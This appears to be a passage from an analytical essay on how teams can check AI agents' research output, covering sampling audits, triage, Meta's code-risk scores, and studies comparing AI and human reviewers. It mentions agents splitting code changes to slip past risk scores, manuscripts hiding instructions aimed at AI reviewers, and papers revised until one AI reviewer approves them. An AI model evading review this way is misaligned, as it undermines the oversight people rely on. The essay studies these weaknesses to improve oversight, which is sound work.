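The two readers found 25 different errors out of an estimated 30, so about five remain. With numbers this small, the estimate could easily be off by four or more through chance alone.

The method assumes that each reader is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other found it. The assumption fails when some errors are easy for everyone and others hard for everyone. In the earlier example, each reader found 55% of the easy errors and 5% of the hard ones. If there were 50 of each, each reader would find about 30 errors, with about 15 in common, nearly all of them easy. The method would estimate a total of about 59 errors instead of 100.

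If nobody can find the hard errors, they don't affect the estimate. None of the 260 readers of the stem-cell paper noticed the impossible heart-failure grade, so comparing their lists would not have revealed it. Readers with different specialties can instead make the estimate far too high. If one checks the statistics and the other the code, their lists will share few errors even if together they find nearly all of them.

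More elaborate models allow for differences between errors or between readers. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) cites a systematic review that identified the three most effective ones for software. Two allow for errors that differ in how easy they are to find, and the third allows for readers who differ in skill, but none allows for both. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), capture–recapture was more accurate for software inspections than fitting a curve to the number of errors found, but it needs at least four inspectors to give suitable estimates. A team short of reviewers would struggle to have four people read every sampled result.

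Someone also has to decide when two readers have found the same error, which can be difficult if one writes that a comparison is unfair and the other that the baseline had too few runs. Gadrich and Katriel show that knowing how many errors each reader found in each item can be enough to estimate the number of errors without matching them. If both readers' counts tend to be high for the same items, the readers are probably finding many of the same errors.

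In their simulations, each item had ten errors on average, and the two readers found 40% and 70% of them. Estimates of the average typically varied by about 2.5 errors with 100 items and by about one with 500. The method assumes that the number of errors varies between items only by chance. If some papers have many more errors than others, both readers will find more in those papers, and the method will underestimate the number of errors.

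*Error seeding* needs only one reader. The team plants known errors in the work and counts how many the reader finds:

estimated natural errors = natural errors found × errors planted / planted errors found

If the team plants 30 errors and the reader finds 10 of them along with 6 natural ones, the estimated detection rate is a third and the estimated number of natural errors is 18. But finding 10 out of 30 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 17% to 53%. In the example of 300 results without an error, the upper bound on the error rate could therefore be from about 2% to nearly 6%, instead of exactly 3%.

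The estimate also depends on planted errors being as hard to find as natural ones. Suppose a reader finds 60% of the planted errors but only 10 of the 50 natural ones. The formula then gives an estimate of 17 natural errors. If the natural errors are so hard that the reader finds none, the estimate is zero however many there are. If the planted errors are harder to find, the estimate is too high, and if the reader finds no planted errors, the formula gives no estimate. Planting copies of real errors from earlier work would probably bring the two kinds closer in difficulty.

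### Audits of discarded documents in lawsuits

Lawyers already use random samples to check large collections that nobody has read in full. In an American lawsuit, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds, and there can be too many for people to read. Lawyers use search terms or trained software to pick out documents that seem relevant, and discard the rest. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define *elusion* as the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

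In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.*, the two sides disagreed about how to check for missing documents. The defendants proposed discussing further searches if the plaintiffs had reason to believe something was missing. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the discarded documents, which could reveal missing documents even if they had no reason to suspect there were any. In a patent case described by the law firm Sidley, both sides agreed to an order that required the plaintiff to take such a sample.

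*In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), an order from a federal court in Illinois, set out a more thorough audit. According to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken*, the sample combined 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software had excluded and nobody had read. An expert judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. This stratified sample can reveal mistakes by both the software and the human reviewers.

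Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, explain why the expert shouldn't know the earlier decisions. They compare auditors who know them to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people who knew the answers. A note saying that an AI reviewer had approved an agent's research could likewise influence the person auditing it.

Expert judgments also differ. Grossman and Cormack expect that an expert who judged a whole collection would find about 65% of the documents that a second expert considered relevant. The error rate an audit finds therefore depends partly on the auditor's own judgment.

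Many legal teams have used samples of about 2,400 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the exact figure of 2,399. That margin applies to the share of documents that are relevant, but Grossman and Cormack note that the margin is several times larger for *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. If only 1% of the documents are relevant, a sample of 2,400 contains about 24 relevant ones. If the search found 70% of those 24, the margin for recall is about 18 percentage points.

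Elusion can also be low when recall is poor. If lawyers hand over 1,000 relevant documents and discard 100,000 others, of which 1% are relevant, they have missed half of the relevant documents. Another ACEDS article gives an elusion sample on its own as an example of inadequate validation. Similarly, a low error rate in unread research doesn't show that reviewers caught most of the errors.

Recall falls further when lawyers filter documents in several steps. In an example from Grossman and Cormack, search terms keep 70% of the relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those, and human reviewers keep 75% of what remains. That leaves 42% of the relevant documents, so an audit of the software alone would overstate recall. Recall would fall in the same way in research if an automatic test passed suspicious results to an AI reviewer, which passed some of them to a person.

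Checking the estimate repeatedly and stopping as soon as it reaches the target also tends to make the estimate too high. Suppose lawyers pick ten relevant documents at random in advance and stop searching once they have found five of them, hoping to have found half of all the relevant documents. Lewis and colleagues show that the search will have found only about 45% on average. Under their corrected rule, the lawyers would wait for the sixth document. Accuracy matters here because courts have penalised parties that missed their stated targets.

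### What a clean audit can't rule out

A clean audit can be very weak evidence when errors have a common cause. The 3% bound assumes that a reader who misses one error still has a one in three chance of finding the next. But suppose all the wrong results share a subtle error, such as a mislabelled column in a data set, and the reader has a one in three chance of being able to recognise it. There is then a two in three chance that the reader will miss it every time, however many results they read. Adding a reader with different expertise would help more than enlarging the sample.

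Similar errors also make a sample less informative if the team picks whole groups of results. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* deals with this for animals from the same farm by taking the sample size that unrelated animals would require and multiplying it by

1 + (*b* − 1) × *ρ*

where *b* is the number of animals tested per farm and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. A reader of agents' work might save time by choosing 30 runs at random and reading ten results from each, since results from the same run share code. If *ρ* is 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so those 300 results tell the reader only as much as about 55 unrelated ones would. The bound on the error rate rises from 1% to 5.5%, even for a reader who finds every error. Drawing the 300 results individually from the whole collection avoids this loss.

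An audit's estimate also applies only to the work the team sampled from. A new model, different instructions or harder problems can change the error rate. At two hours a result, reading 300 results takes 600 hours, or 30 working days for the invented team if it reviews nothing else. By then the developer may have replaced the model. Small, continuous samples would probably reveal a sudden rise in errors sooner, but each would give a looser bound on the error rate.

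Finally, an error rate counts every wrong result equally. Meletis and colleagues describe an alternative standard for disease surveillance, the expected cost of error, which multiplies the probability of missing an infection by the harm that missing it would cause. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 results are wrong. Ninety-nine of those errors would each waste an hour, and the other would ruin a year's work. A random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including the more harmful error. If the team can tell in advance which results could do such damage, it should read those in addition to the random sample.

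## Choosing which results a person should read

A team that can't read everything will want to start with the results that could do the most damage. *Triage* is a rule for deciding which results get human attention, how much and in what order. It is meant to prevent harm, whereas an audit sample is meant to measure it, so the two select different results. Triage favours results that are likely to be wrong or would do a lot of damage if they were. Their error rate is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate among the rest.

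### Ranking by harm prevented

Reading an item prevents harm only if the item contains an error, the reader finds it and the error would have mattered. A team with limited reading time should therefore rank items by

probability of error × chance that a reader finds it × harm if missed / reading time

Reviewers can rank results by how much harm an hour spent reading each one would prevent on average. Working down the list until time runs out is close to the best plan when each result takes little time to read compared with the total available. With a few long results, a different selection may use the time better.

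In the following invented example, a reader has three hours and four items waiting. The table measures harm in hours of lost work.

| Item | Probability of error | Chance of finding it | Harm if missed | Reading time | Harm prevented per hour of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to an evaluation | 10% | 40% | 200 hours | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Surprising result | 40% | 30% | 50 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours |
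| Routine code change | 5% | 50% | 10 hours | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| Long literature summary | 60% | 50% | 10 hours | 5 hours | 0.6 hours |

The evaluation is the team's test for scoring its agents' work, so an error in it would distort every later score. The reader should spend the three hours checking the evaluation and the surprising result, because doing so prevents 14 hours of lost work on average. Someone who ranked the items by probability of error alone would start with the literature summary and still be reading it when the time ran out. Checking such a summary is slow because the reader has to go back to the original papers, as *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out.

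Estimating these numbers also takes time. If a person spent five minutes on each of the hypothetical team's 40 daily experiments, triage would use up more than three of the team's 20 reading hours. According to Naito, sorting by content poses a dilemma, because people who do it use up the capacity they are trying to save, and an AI system that does it can make mistakes. He proposes relying on features that anyone can count, such as a document's pages and cited references. Those features help predict reading time but are much less useful for estimating the probability of error or the harm an error would cause.

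### When the harm is uncertain

The average harm from an error can differ greatly from the most likely harm. An error in the routine code change would usually waste 10 hours. But suppose there is a 2% chance that the change affects a data store used by every experiment, and that an error would then waste 2,000 hours. The average harm is then about 50 hours, and the code change moves from third place to second, with 5 hours of harm prevented per hour of reading.

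The new ranking depends heavily on the 2% estimate. The code change ranks above the surprising result if the chance is more than about 1%, and above the evaluation if it is more than about 3.5%. Few teams could tell those probabilities apart, so it would be more useful to spend five minutes checking whether the change affects the data store. The change moves to the top of the list if it does, and back to third if it doesn't.

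Averages can also mislead when the worst errors are the hardest to find. If the reader would notice only 10% of errors that damage the data store, instead of 50%, reading the code change prevents about 1.8 hours of harm per hour spent, and the change ranks third again. An automatic test of the data store might then do more good than a reader.

### Risk scores for code changes

Meta estimates part of this ranking automatically with its Diff Risk Score, which predicts how likely a code change, or *diff*, is to cause a severe fault that affects users. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes models that Meta trained on past changes, including those that caused such faults. Holding back a random 10% of changes would stop about 10% of the faults, so a useful model has to do better than that.

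| Riskiest changes held back | Severe faults caught | Improvement over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 3.7 times |
| 10% | 27.9% | 2.8 times |
| 50% | 84.6% | 1.7 times |

These figures are for a simple regression model, which did better than a language model called StarBERT. The score is informative, but a team that read only the riskiest tenth of changes would miss those behind 72% of the severe faults. A later version may be more accurate. Adams and colleagues mention catching 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging 10% of all changes, but they give this as an example of what Meta optimises the score for, so it may be a target rather than a result.

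Programmers reviewing a change see its risk score, the reasons for it, such as an unusually large number of changed lines, and suggestions for reducing the risk, such as better tests. According to *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), engineers often regard the score as a black box, and they can't tell from a number alone what to fix. For teams outside large companies, *DRS-OSS* (Sayedsalehi, 2025) offers an open-source risk score that they can retrain on their own data.

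RADAR, the Meta system that merges some low-risk code changes without a human reviewer, uses different risk thresholds for changes from different sources. By default, a change written by a person must be among the safest 5% to skip human review. Changes from most AI tools must be among the safest 20%, and those from AI tasks with a strong safety record among the safest 50%. The limit is probably more generous for AI because those tasks are narrow and repetitive. Some changes come from scripts that apply a fixed transformation across the code base, and Meta approves the script once instead of reviewing each change it makes.

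Meta also relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, after which RADAR's approval rate reached 60%. Adams and colleagues say this did not make the system less safe, but they report revert and incident rates only for the whole period, so readers can't check how much risk the change added. They also say that experts examined every incident, apparently concluding that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If the experts are right, reading those changes would have prevented none of the harm. But they were judging in hindsight, Meta has an interest in the answer, and they may have underestimated what a careful reader would notice.

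### Sending consequential work to people

A team can also send some work to people regardless of its risk score, because a mistake would be hard to undo or many other results would depend on it. RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act (an American law on financial reporting) and types of AI task that have caused incidents. It also waits before merging an AI-written change, so a person can still reject it. This delay adds little reading time and makes some mistakes reversible, but only if somebody looks at the change before it is merged.

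For research, Celik and Al-Hashimi propose *decision gates*, which are points that a project can't pass until someone has checked the claims the next stage depends on or a named person has accepted the remaining uncertainty. The team keeps a map of what depends on what to show which claims matter most, and should rank an unread result again as more experiments come to rely on it. The proposal is sensible, but Celik and Al-Hashimi present no trial of it, and keeping the map accurate would itself take work.

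### Doubtful items and expert hierarchies

Reading time depends on how doubtful an item is. *The verification hill* (Lamba, 2026), an economics working paper, derives verification time from sequential inference, in which someone gathers evidence until they can decide. According to Achim, Lamba then studies how triage and organisational hierarchies allocate scarce expert attention.

Wald's sequential tests show how doubt about a result can be connected to the time spent reading it. Suppose a reader collects small pieces of evidence and stops when 95% sure that the result is right or 95% sure that it is wrong. On average, a result that starts with a 50% chance of being wrong takes this reader about three times as long as one that starts with a 10% chance. The first result is five times as likely to be wrong, but its chance of being wrong per hour of reading is less than twice as high.

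In a simple hierarchy, less experienced readers settle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to an expert. This saves the expert's time, but the expert never sees the errors that the first readers miss. The same problem occurs when lawyers filter documents in several steps.

An AI system can also do the first reading. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in a fact-checking experiment that the best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people. Showing those people the AI's prediction as well added almost nothing. A confident AI can still be wrong, so in research a person may need to read an item the AI is sure about if an error would be very harmful.

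### The selection trap

If good ideas are rare, most of the promising results that teams want people to read can be false, even when the test is fairly reliable.

Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas, of which 1%, or 10, work. The test has 80% power, meaning that it detects 80% of the ideas that work, and a 5% false-positive rate, meaning that 5% of the ideas that don't work pass anyway. The agents then report

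- 10 × 80% = 8 real successes
- 990 × 5% = 49.5 false ones

About 86% of the "successes" are false. Reading all the "successes" at two hours each would take 115 hours, or nearly six days of the invented team's reading time. In the example with four items, the surprising result had a 40% probability of error. If it came from a search like this one, 86% would be a better estimate, and each hour spent reading it would prevent more than 6 hours of harm instead of 3.

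Rerunning the successes before anyone reads them is usually a better use of resources. Repeating the same test on every success with fresh data leaves about 6.4 real successes and 2.5 false ones. The false share falls to 28%, and the invented team could read the remaining results in about 18 hours, less than one day of its reading time. The reruns add only about 6% to the number of experiments, but they also discard one in five of the ideas that work.

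The team could instead use a stricter test from the start. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the same power, about 11% of the successes would be false. But each of the 1,000 ideas would need two to two and a half times as many runs, so retesting only the successes takes far less computing. Neither method helps with an error that recurs every time. If test data has leaked into the training data, a useless idea can pass repeatedly, and a person still has to look for the leak.

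Screening many ideas can be worthwhile despite these false successes. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) models a search in which a cheap, noisy test scores *K* records and experts verify the *B* most promising. The information gained has one part that grows in proportion to *B* and another that grows in proportion to

√(*J* × *K* × *B*)

where *J* measures the quality of the cheap test. Screening four times as many records therefore doubles the second part without using any more expert time. When experts can verify only a tiny share of the records, though, the gain is large only if a few records score far above the rest.

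### How triage goes wrong

A risk score can be trained only on errors that somebody has found. Suppose crashes and leaked test data are equally common in a team's experiments, but the team has found 60% of the crashes and 5% of the leaks. Its records then contain 12 crashes for every leak. Readers who follow a score trained on those records will check experiments that look likely to crash. They will find more crashes, which will be used to train the next version of the score. Naito makes the same point about institutions, which respond to the errors they observe while undetected errors can increase as volume grows.

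People can also learn how to get changes past the score. A programmer whose large change looks risky can split it into five small ones that together do the same thing. An agent might do this without intending to avoid review, if its small changes have succeeded more often. Achim's researchers exploit the same weakness for the opposite purpose, making weak work look ambitious to attract a better review. RADAR limits each type of AI task to between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, which at least restricts how much can get through before someone notices.

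Small errors can add up even when none of them is important enough for a person to review. If 200 changes each make a program half a percent slower, the program ends up taking about 2.7 times as long to run. Ranking the changes one at a time won't reveal this, because the harm from each is tiny, so somebody has to measure the whole program from time to time.

The ranking can also leave whole categories unread. Literature summaries came last in the example because they take a long time to check, and if more urgent work arrives every day, nobody will ever read one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) similarly predicts that, across the economy, experts will work where budgets and liability are high, and organisations will use work without expert oversight when it is too expensive to check. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* argues that the tasks most worth delegating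 are also the hardest to verify. If so, dividing by reading time could lead people to skip much of the work that agents are most useful for.

### Reserving some reading time for random items

A team can protect against some of these failures by also reading a random sample of the items that triage would leave unread. The sample can reveal that a category is much worse than the team assumed. It also provides the risk score with examples that the score did not select, and makes it harder for anyone to predict which items will go unread.

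When readers review random items, they miss harm they would have prevented by following the ranking. Suppose the invented team reserves four of its 20 daily hours for random items, enough for two experiments. If each hour of reading would have saved three hours of work under the ranking but saves only half an hour when spent on random items, the team loses 10 hours of work a day.

Reading random experiments also improves the ranking slowly. In 20 working days the team would read 40 of them. If one in ten contained an error, four would be wrong, and a reader who finds 30% of errors would probably find only one. If half were wrong, the reader would find about six, which should be enough to change the ranking. The records would still include too few cases of leaked test data, because readers tend to miss it in randomly chosen experiments too.

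The right share to reserve therefore depends on how much the team trusts its estimates. A new model or a new kind of task is a good reason to raise the share, since past errors may then predict future ones poorly. The team can also have someone occasionally read results from every category, including the long literature summaries.

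## How much checking AI reviewers can take over

An AI reviewer is a language model, often an agent with tools, that examines work produced by a person or another model. It can read everything in a backlog, including the long literature summaries that human readers never reach. How much this adds to human capacity depends on what people do with its verdict. They can use the reviewer as a filter and read only the work it has passed, use it as an assistant and examine the work themselves with its review beside them, or let it replace them and accept its verdict as final.

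The hypothetical team's agents finish 40 experiments a day, four of which contain errors. If the team adds an AI reviewer that finds 60% of errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of correct experiments, the reviewer will on average flag six experiments a day and pass 34, of which 1.6 will contain errors.

If the team uses the AI reviewer as a filter, people read 10 of the 34 experiments it passes. If they catch 30% of the remaining errors, less than 4% of the work they approve would be wrong, compared with nearly 8% without the filter. But they would still approve at most 10 experiments a day. If the AI replaces human readers, the team can use all 34 experiments. Of these, 4.7% are wrong, a lower rate than human readers achieve alone, provided the AI finds 60% of the errors. If it finds only 20%, about 9% of what it passes is wrong, which is hardly better than no review.

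A filter saves much more reading when most of the work is bad. In the attempt on Erdős's problems, 137 of the 200 graded solutions were wrong. The same AI reviewer would have removed about 88 of the 200 before anyone read them, including six of the 63 correct ones.

Human reviewers can still find fault with papers that pass automated review. For *MLReplicate* (2026), three people reviewed each of 10 AI-generated papers that an automated pipeline had accepted, and they were markedly more critical than the pipeline. They knew an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher.

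AI assistance seems to speed up decisions more than it improves them. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 GitHub projects. Reviews that an AI agent started, or that involved several agents, tended to reach a decision faster, but their quality was no better. Projects may have given agents the easier changes, which could explain part of the difference in speed.

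### Forty-five scientists grade the reviews

In May 2026, Kim, Yoon and colleagues published the most detailed comparison so far of human and AI reviewers. They collected the original referees' reports on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. The models could search the web and open the papers' data and code. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms. They judged whether each one was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

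| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewers in the last column is statistically significant, but the other two models' leads are not. The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewers, but more of their correct criticisms mattered. An AI review contained about four criticisms, so an author or editor would have to find and discard about two wrong ones for every three reviews.

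The scientists complained most often that the AI reviewers didn't know what a field considers normal. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that the laboratory, CERN, routinely keeps internal. AI reviewers also claimed that things were missing when they weren't. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air pollution paper for ignoring a known bias, although the paper gave an equation to correct it. But the AI reviewers did read the authors' code, which one scientist admitted to rarely doing because it takes so long.

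The study can't give a detection rate because nobody knew how many errors the papers contained. A reviewer who made four good points but missed a fatal error would still get a perfect score. The closest substitute is the share of one human reviewer's criticisms that another reviewer also raised, which was 26% for a second human and 27% for an AI reviewer. About a quarter of the AI's criticisms were ones no human reviewer raised, and 82% of those were correct. These results are a good reason to add one AI reviewer to a human panel.

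Tests with planted errors suggest that detection depends heavily on the kind of error. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test in which automated checkers found nearly all the failures in running code when they had the logs, but fewer of the mismatches between a paper and its code. In another study they cite, agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. The *BMJ*'s human reviewers were also especially likely to miss contextual errors.

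### An AI judge for the AI reviewers

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark graded by an AI judge to avoid repeating 469 hours of expert grading for every new model. Newer models did not clearly do better on it. Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39.0% of the best human criticisms, compared with 38.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, but a slightly smaller share of Opus 4.7's own criticisms met the standard. GPT-6 Astra, which did much of the reviewing in Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment, is newer than all the models tested.

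The AI judge seems more lenient than the scientists. It rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, while the scientists rated 60.0% that way. The two figures may come from different sets of reviews, but the papers reviewed seem mostly the same.

Kim and colleagues had tested AI judges beforehand and found that they agreed with a scientist about as often as two scientists agreed with each other. The judges could still be biased. When two scientists disagree, either may be the stricter one, so their differences partly cancel out over many criticisms. If an AI judge is usually the more approving one, the differences add up.

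### Nine judges worth about two votes

If one AI reviewer misses too many errors, a laboratory can easily run nine. Nine independent reviewers that each detect 30% of errors would together miss only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of them. The share missed falls exponentially as reviewers are added, but only if the reviewers miss errors independently.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent models are. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then calculated the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel:

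effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if they err independently to 1 if they always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes.

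When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. The majority vote was correct for 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model for 71.8%.

Correlated reviewers would also miss far more errors as a group. Suppose nine reviewers each find 30% of the errors, and their misses are as correlated as the mistakes of Kohli's judges. Under a standard model of how difficulty varies from one error to the next (the beta-binomial), the nine together would miss about 32% of the errors, compared with 4% if their misses were independent.

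These tasks were much simpler than reviewing research, and some of the sentence pairs were so ambiguous that answers counted as errors may have been reasonable readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that ten openly available models were worth only 3.5 independent judges.

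The reviews of the *Nature*-family papers show the same tendency in a more realistic task. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. Both criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with about 3% from two humans and 5% from a human and an AI. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less new criticism than a human would.

Choosing models from different developers makes their errors only slightly less correlated. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

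Using a different method of checking is probably more effective than using a different model. Rerunning an experiment can expose a wrong number even if every AI reviewer accepts the write-up. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that an agent raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of 111 published physics papers when it tried to reproduce their calculations. A proof assistant can reject a false step that every reader accepts. Human reviewers also appear more independent of AI reviewers than AI reviewers are of one another, since a human and an AI make the same criticisms less often than two AIs do.

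### ScientistTwo and its reviewers

An AI reviewer can also become less informative when authors revise their work to satisfy it. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that starts from a published machine-learning problem, tries to beat the best known method and writes a paper about the result. An AI reviewer called ScholarPeer scores each draft from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8, other agents run more experiments, revise the paper and resubmit it.

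The team also scored the papers with a second AI reviewer, from Stanford, that had not been used in developing the system. The table shows how many of 49 papers each reviewer would have accepted.

| Rounds of revision | ScholarPeer | Stanford reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 24 |
| 1 | 39 | 36 |
| 2 | 46 | 34 |

The first round of revisions seems to have improved the papers, since the Stanford reviewer, which had not guided the revisions, also accepted many more of them. After the second round, ScholarPeer accepted seven more papers, while the Stanford reviewer accepted two fewer. A drop of two could easily be chance, but the Stanford reviewer's decisions show no sign of the improvement that ScholarPeer's scores suggest.

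The two reviewers also disagree about whether these AI papers are better than the human-written ones they started from, which the ICML conference had selected as highlights. ScholarPeer accepted 94% of the AI papers and 80% of the human ones. The Stanford reviewer accepted 69% of the AI papers and 97% of the human ones. Someone using only ScholarPeer would have concluded that the system outperformed some of the field's best researchers.

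People read 33 of ScientistTwo's 86 papers. Their favourable ratings are good evidence about the other 53 only if the 33 were representative.

More specific checks found problems that were easier to confirm. An automated audit of 50 of the system's papers reproduced the reported scores for every paper, but it found that 11 papers described a method that did not match the code and that 19 of 1,840 references failed verification. After agents corrected the papers, the audit found no such problems. This clean result is more convincing for the references, because anyone can confirm that a reference exists, while deciding whether a description matches the code takes judgment.

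### An agent finds a faulty checker

In Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment, an AI reviewer found an error in the program that checked the certificates for their numerical bounds. This program was supposed to make review unnecessary, but it had not enforced some of the mathematical conditions that the certificates relied on, and some calculations that should have been exact were off by up to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Once repaired, the program passed only 188 of the 269 bounds, though none of the others turned out to be false.

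The researchers say that agents found and corrected every known error in the output, including the major ones, before any person had looked at it. But people have checked only part of the output, so it may still contain errors that the agents missed. The researchers also didn't have people independently review the same material, so they can't say whether a person would have found the faulty checker sooner.

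Agents also missed an error in this episode. The instructions required a fresh agent to review every result, so at least one had presumably approved the bounds while the checker was faulty. A mechanical check adds independence only if the checking program is sound. This checker was new, unlike Lean's small checking program, which many people have examined over the years.

### When to trust a measured error rate

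Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a field could rely on AI review alone for a given kind of result once audits of the field's own work found the current model at least as accurate as human reviewers. People would take over again if a later audit found the model less accurate. Human reviewers typically miss about two-thirds of planted errors, so requiring near-perfect AI review would hold it to a standard that people have never met. Although an AI agent has no reputation to lose, they consider a measured record a better basis for trust than a reputation that nobody checks.

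The main objection is that audits can overstate how well an AI reviewer performs, because errors that both the reviewer and the expert auditors miss never count against it. Agreement with past human decisions is an even weaker test, because human reviewers often disagree with each other. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) compares an AI reviewer's verdicts with human decisions on ICLR papers, but human committees at NeurIPS rejected about half of the papers that another committee had accepted.

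A detection rate that is accurate for planted errors can also fail to predict how many of the errors remaining in agents' work a reviewer will find. Suppose an agent's draft contains ten errors and an AI reviewer can recognise six of them. The agent runs that reviewer, fixes the six errors and submits the paper to a journal that uses the same reviewer. The journal's reviewer finds none of the four remaining errors, although its measured detection rate is 60%.

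Authors can also adapt in less honest ways. Wang and colleagues describe manuscripts with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, and experiments in which authors raised their scores without improving the evidence. They conclude that fixed tests can overstate how reliable AI reviewers are once authors can query the reviewers and adapt.

These objections are strongest where only a reader's judgment can show that the AI was wrong, such as on whether a study's design supports its conclusion. They matter much less where a rerun, a proof assistant or a library catalogue can settle the question. Replacing the human reader already looks reasonable for those checks, if audits support it. For checks that need a reader's judgment, auditors should sample work that has passed the agents' own checks, and some of the auditors shouldn't see the AI's verdict.

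Such audits take human time, but the amount hardly depends on how much the agents produce. For the invented team, reading 300 results closely takes 600 hours. If a new model made the audit out of date every 40 working days, repeating it would take three-quarters of the team's 800 reading hours in that period. The agents would produce 1,600 experiments in the same period, or 16,000 if they worked ten times as fast, and one audit of the same size could cover either number.

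AI judges can't do most of this auditing. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of expert-checked answers needed. If that carries over to reviewing research, people would still have to read about 150 of the 300 results each time the model changed.

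## Fields whose data or proofs outran their experts

Long before AI agents began writing papers, some fields had more material than their experts could examine. Particle physicists discard nearly all of their data. Mathematicians rewrote a proof that had exhausted its referees so that a computer could check it, astronomers recruited volunteers, and the US military began using software to search video. Each solution relied on something that research by agents only partly has.

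### Collisions that nobody records

In the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second. ATLAS, one of the collider's main detectors, stores about 1.5 megabytes for each recorded crossing, called an *event*, so keeping every event would mean storing about 60 terabytes a second. That is far more than the experiment can transmit, store or process, and no physicist could look through even the events it keeps.

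A *trigger* is a system that selects which events to keep. The rates below come from *The ATLAS Trigger System* (Toffolin, 2026), and the time limit for the electronics comes from *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024).

| Stage | Time to decide | Events per second left |
|---|---|---|
| Bunch crossings | — | 40,000,000 |
| Custom electronics | Under 2.5 microseconds | About 100,000 |
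| Software on about 60,000 processor cores | Typically within 300 milliseconds | About 3,000 |

ATLAS keeps about one event in 13,000. Physicists choose the criteria for keeping an event in advance, such as the presence of a particle of a certain type above a certain energy.

Physicists check the trigger partly with particles they already understand. For example, a Z boson can decay into two muons. If one muon was enough to get the event recorded, they can check whether the trigger also detected the other. This gives them a detection rate for muons.

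They also keep a *zero-bias* sample of events picked at random, whatever they contain. *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* (2020) describes a variant that mixes random events with a larger share of interesting ones, recorded at 300 events a second for about an hour. Weights on the million or so events restore the proportions of a random sample. The software stage doesn't filter these events, so physicists can use them to test a new selection and predict how many events it would keep.

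A random sample reveals little about very rare events. If a million random events show no sign of some process, the rule of three still allows it to occur in up to three events per million. At roughly 30 million collisions a second, that is up to 90 times a second. Nachman and Rubbo (2016), in *A Bottom Line for the LHC Data by Leveraging Pileup*, suggest a way to enlarge the sample. Dozens of protons collide in each crossing, so a recorded event also contains collisions that played no part in its selection. But by the end of the collider's planned upgrade, these extra collisions would amount to less than 1% of the collisions in the data that CMS, another main detector, recorded from 2016 to 2018.

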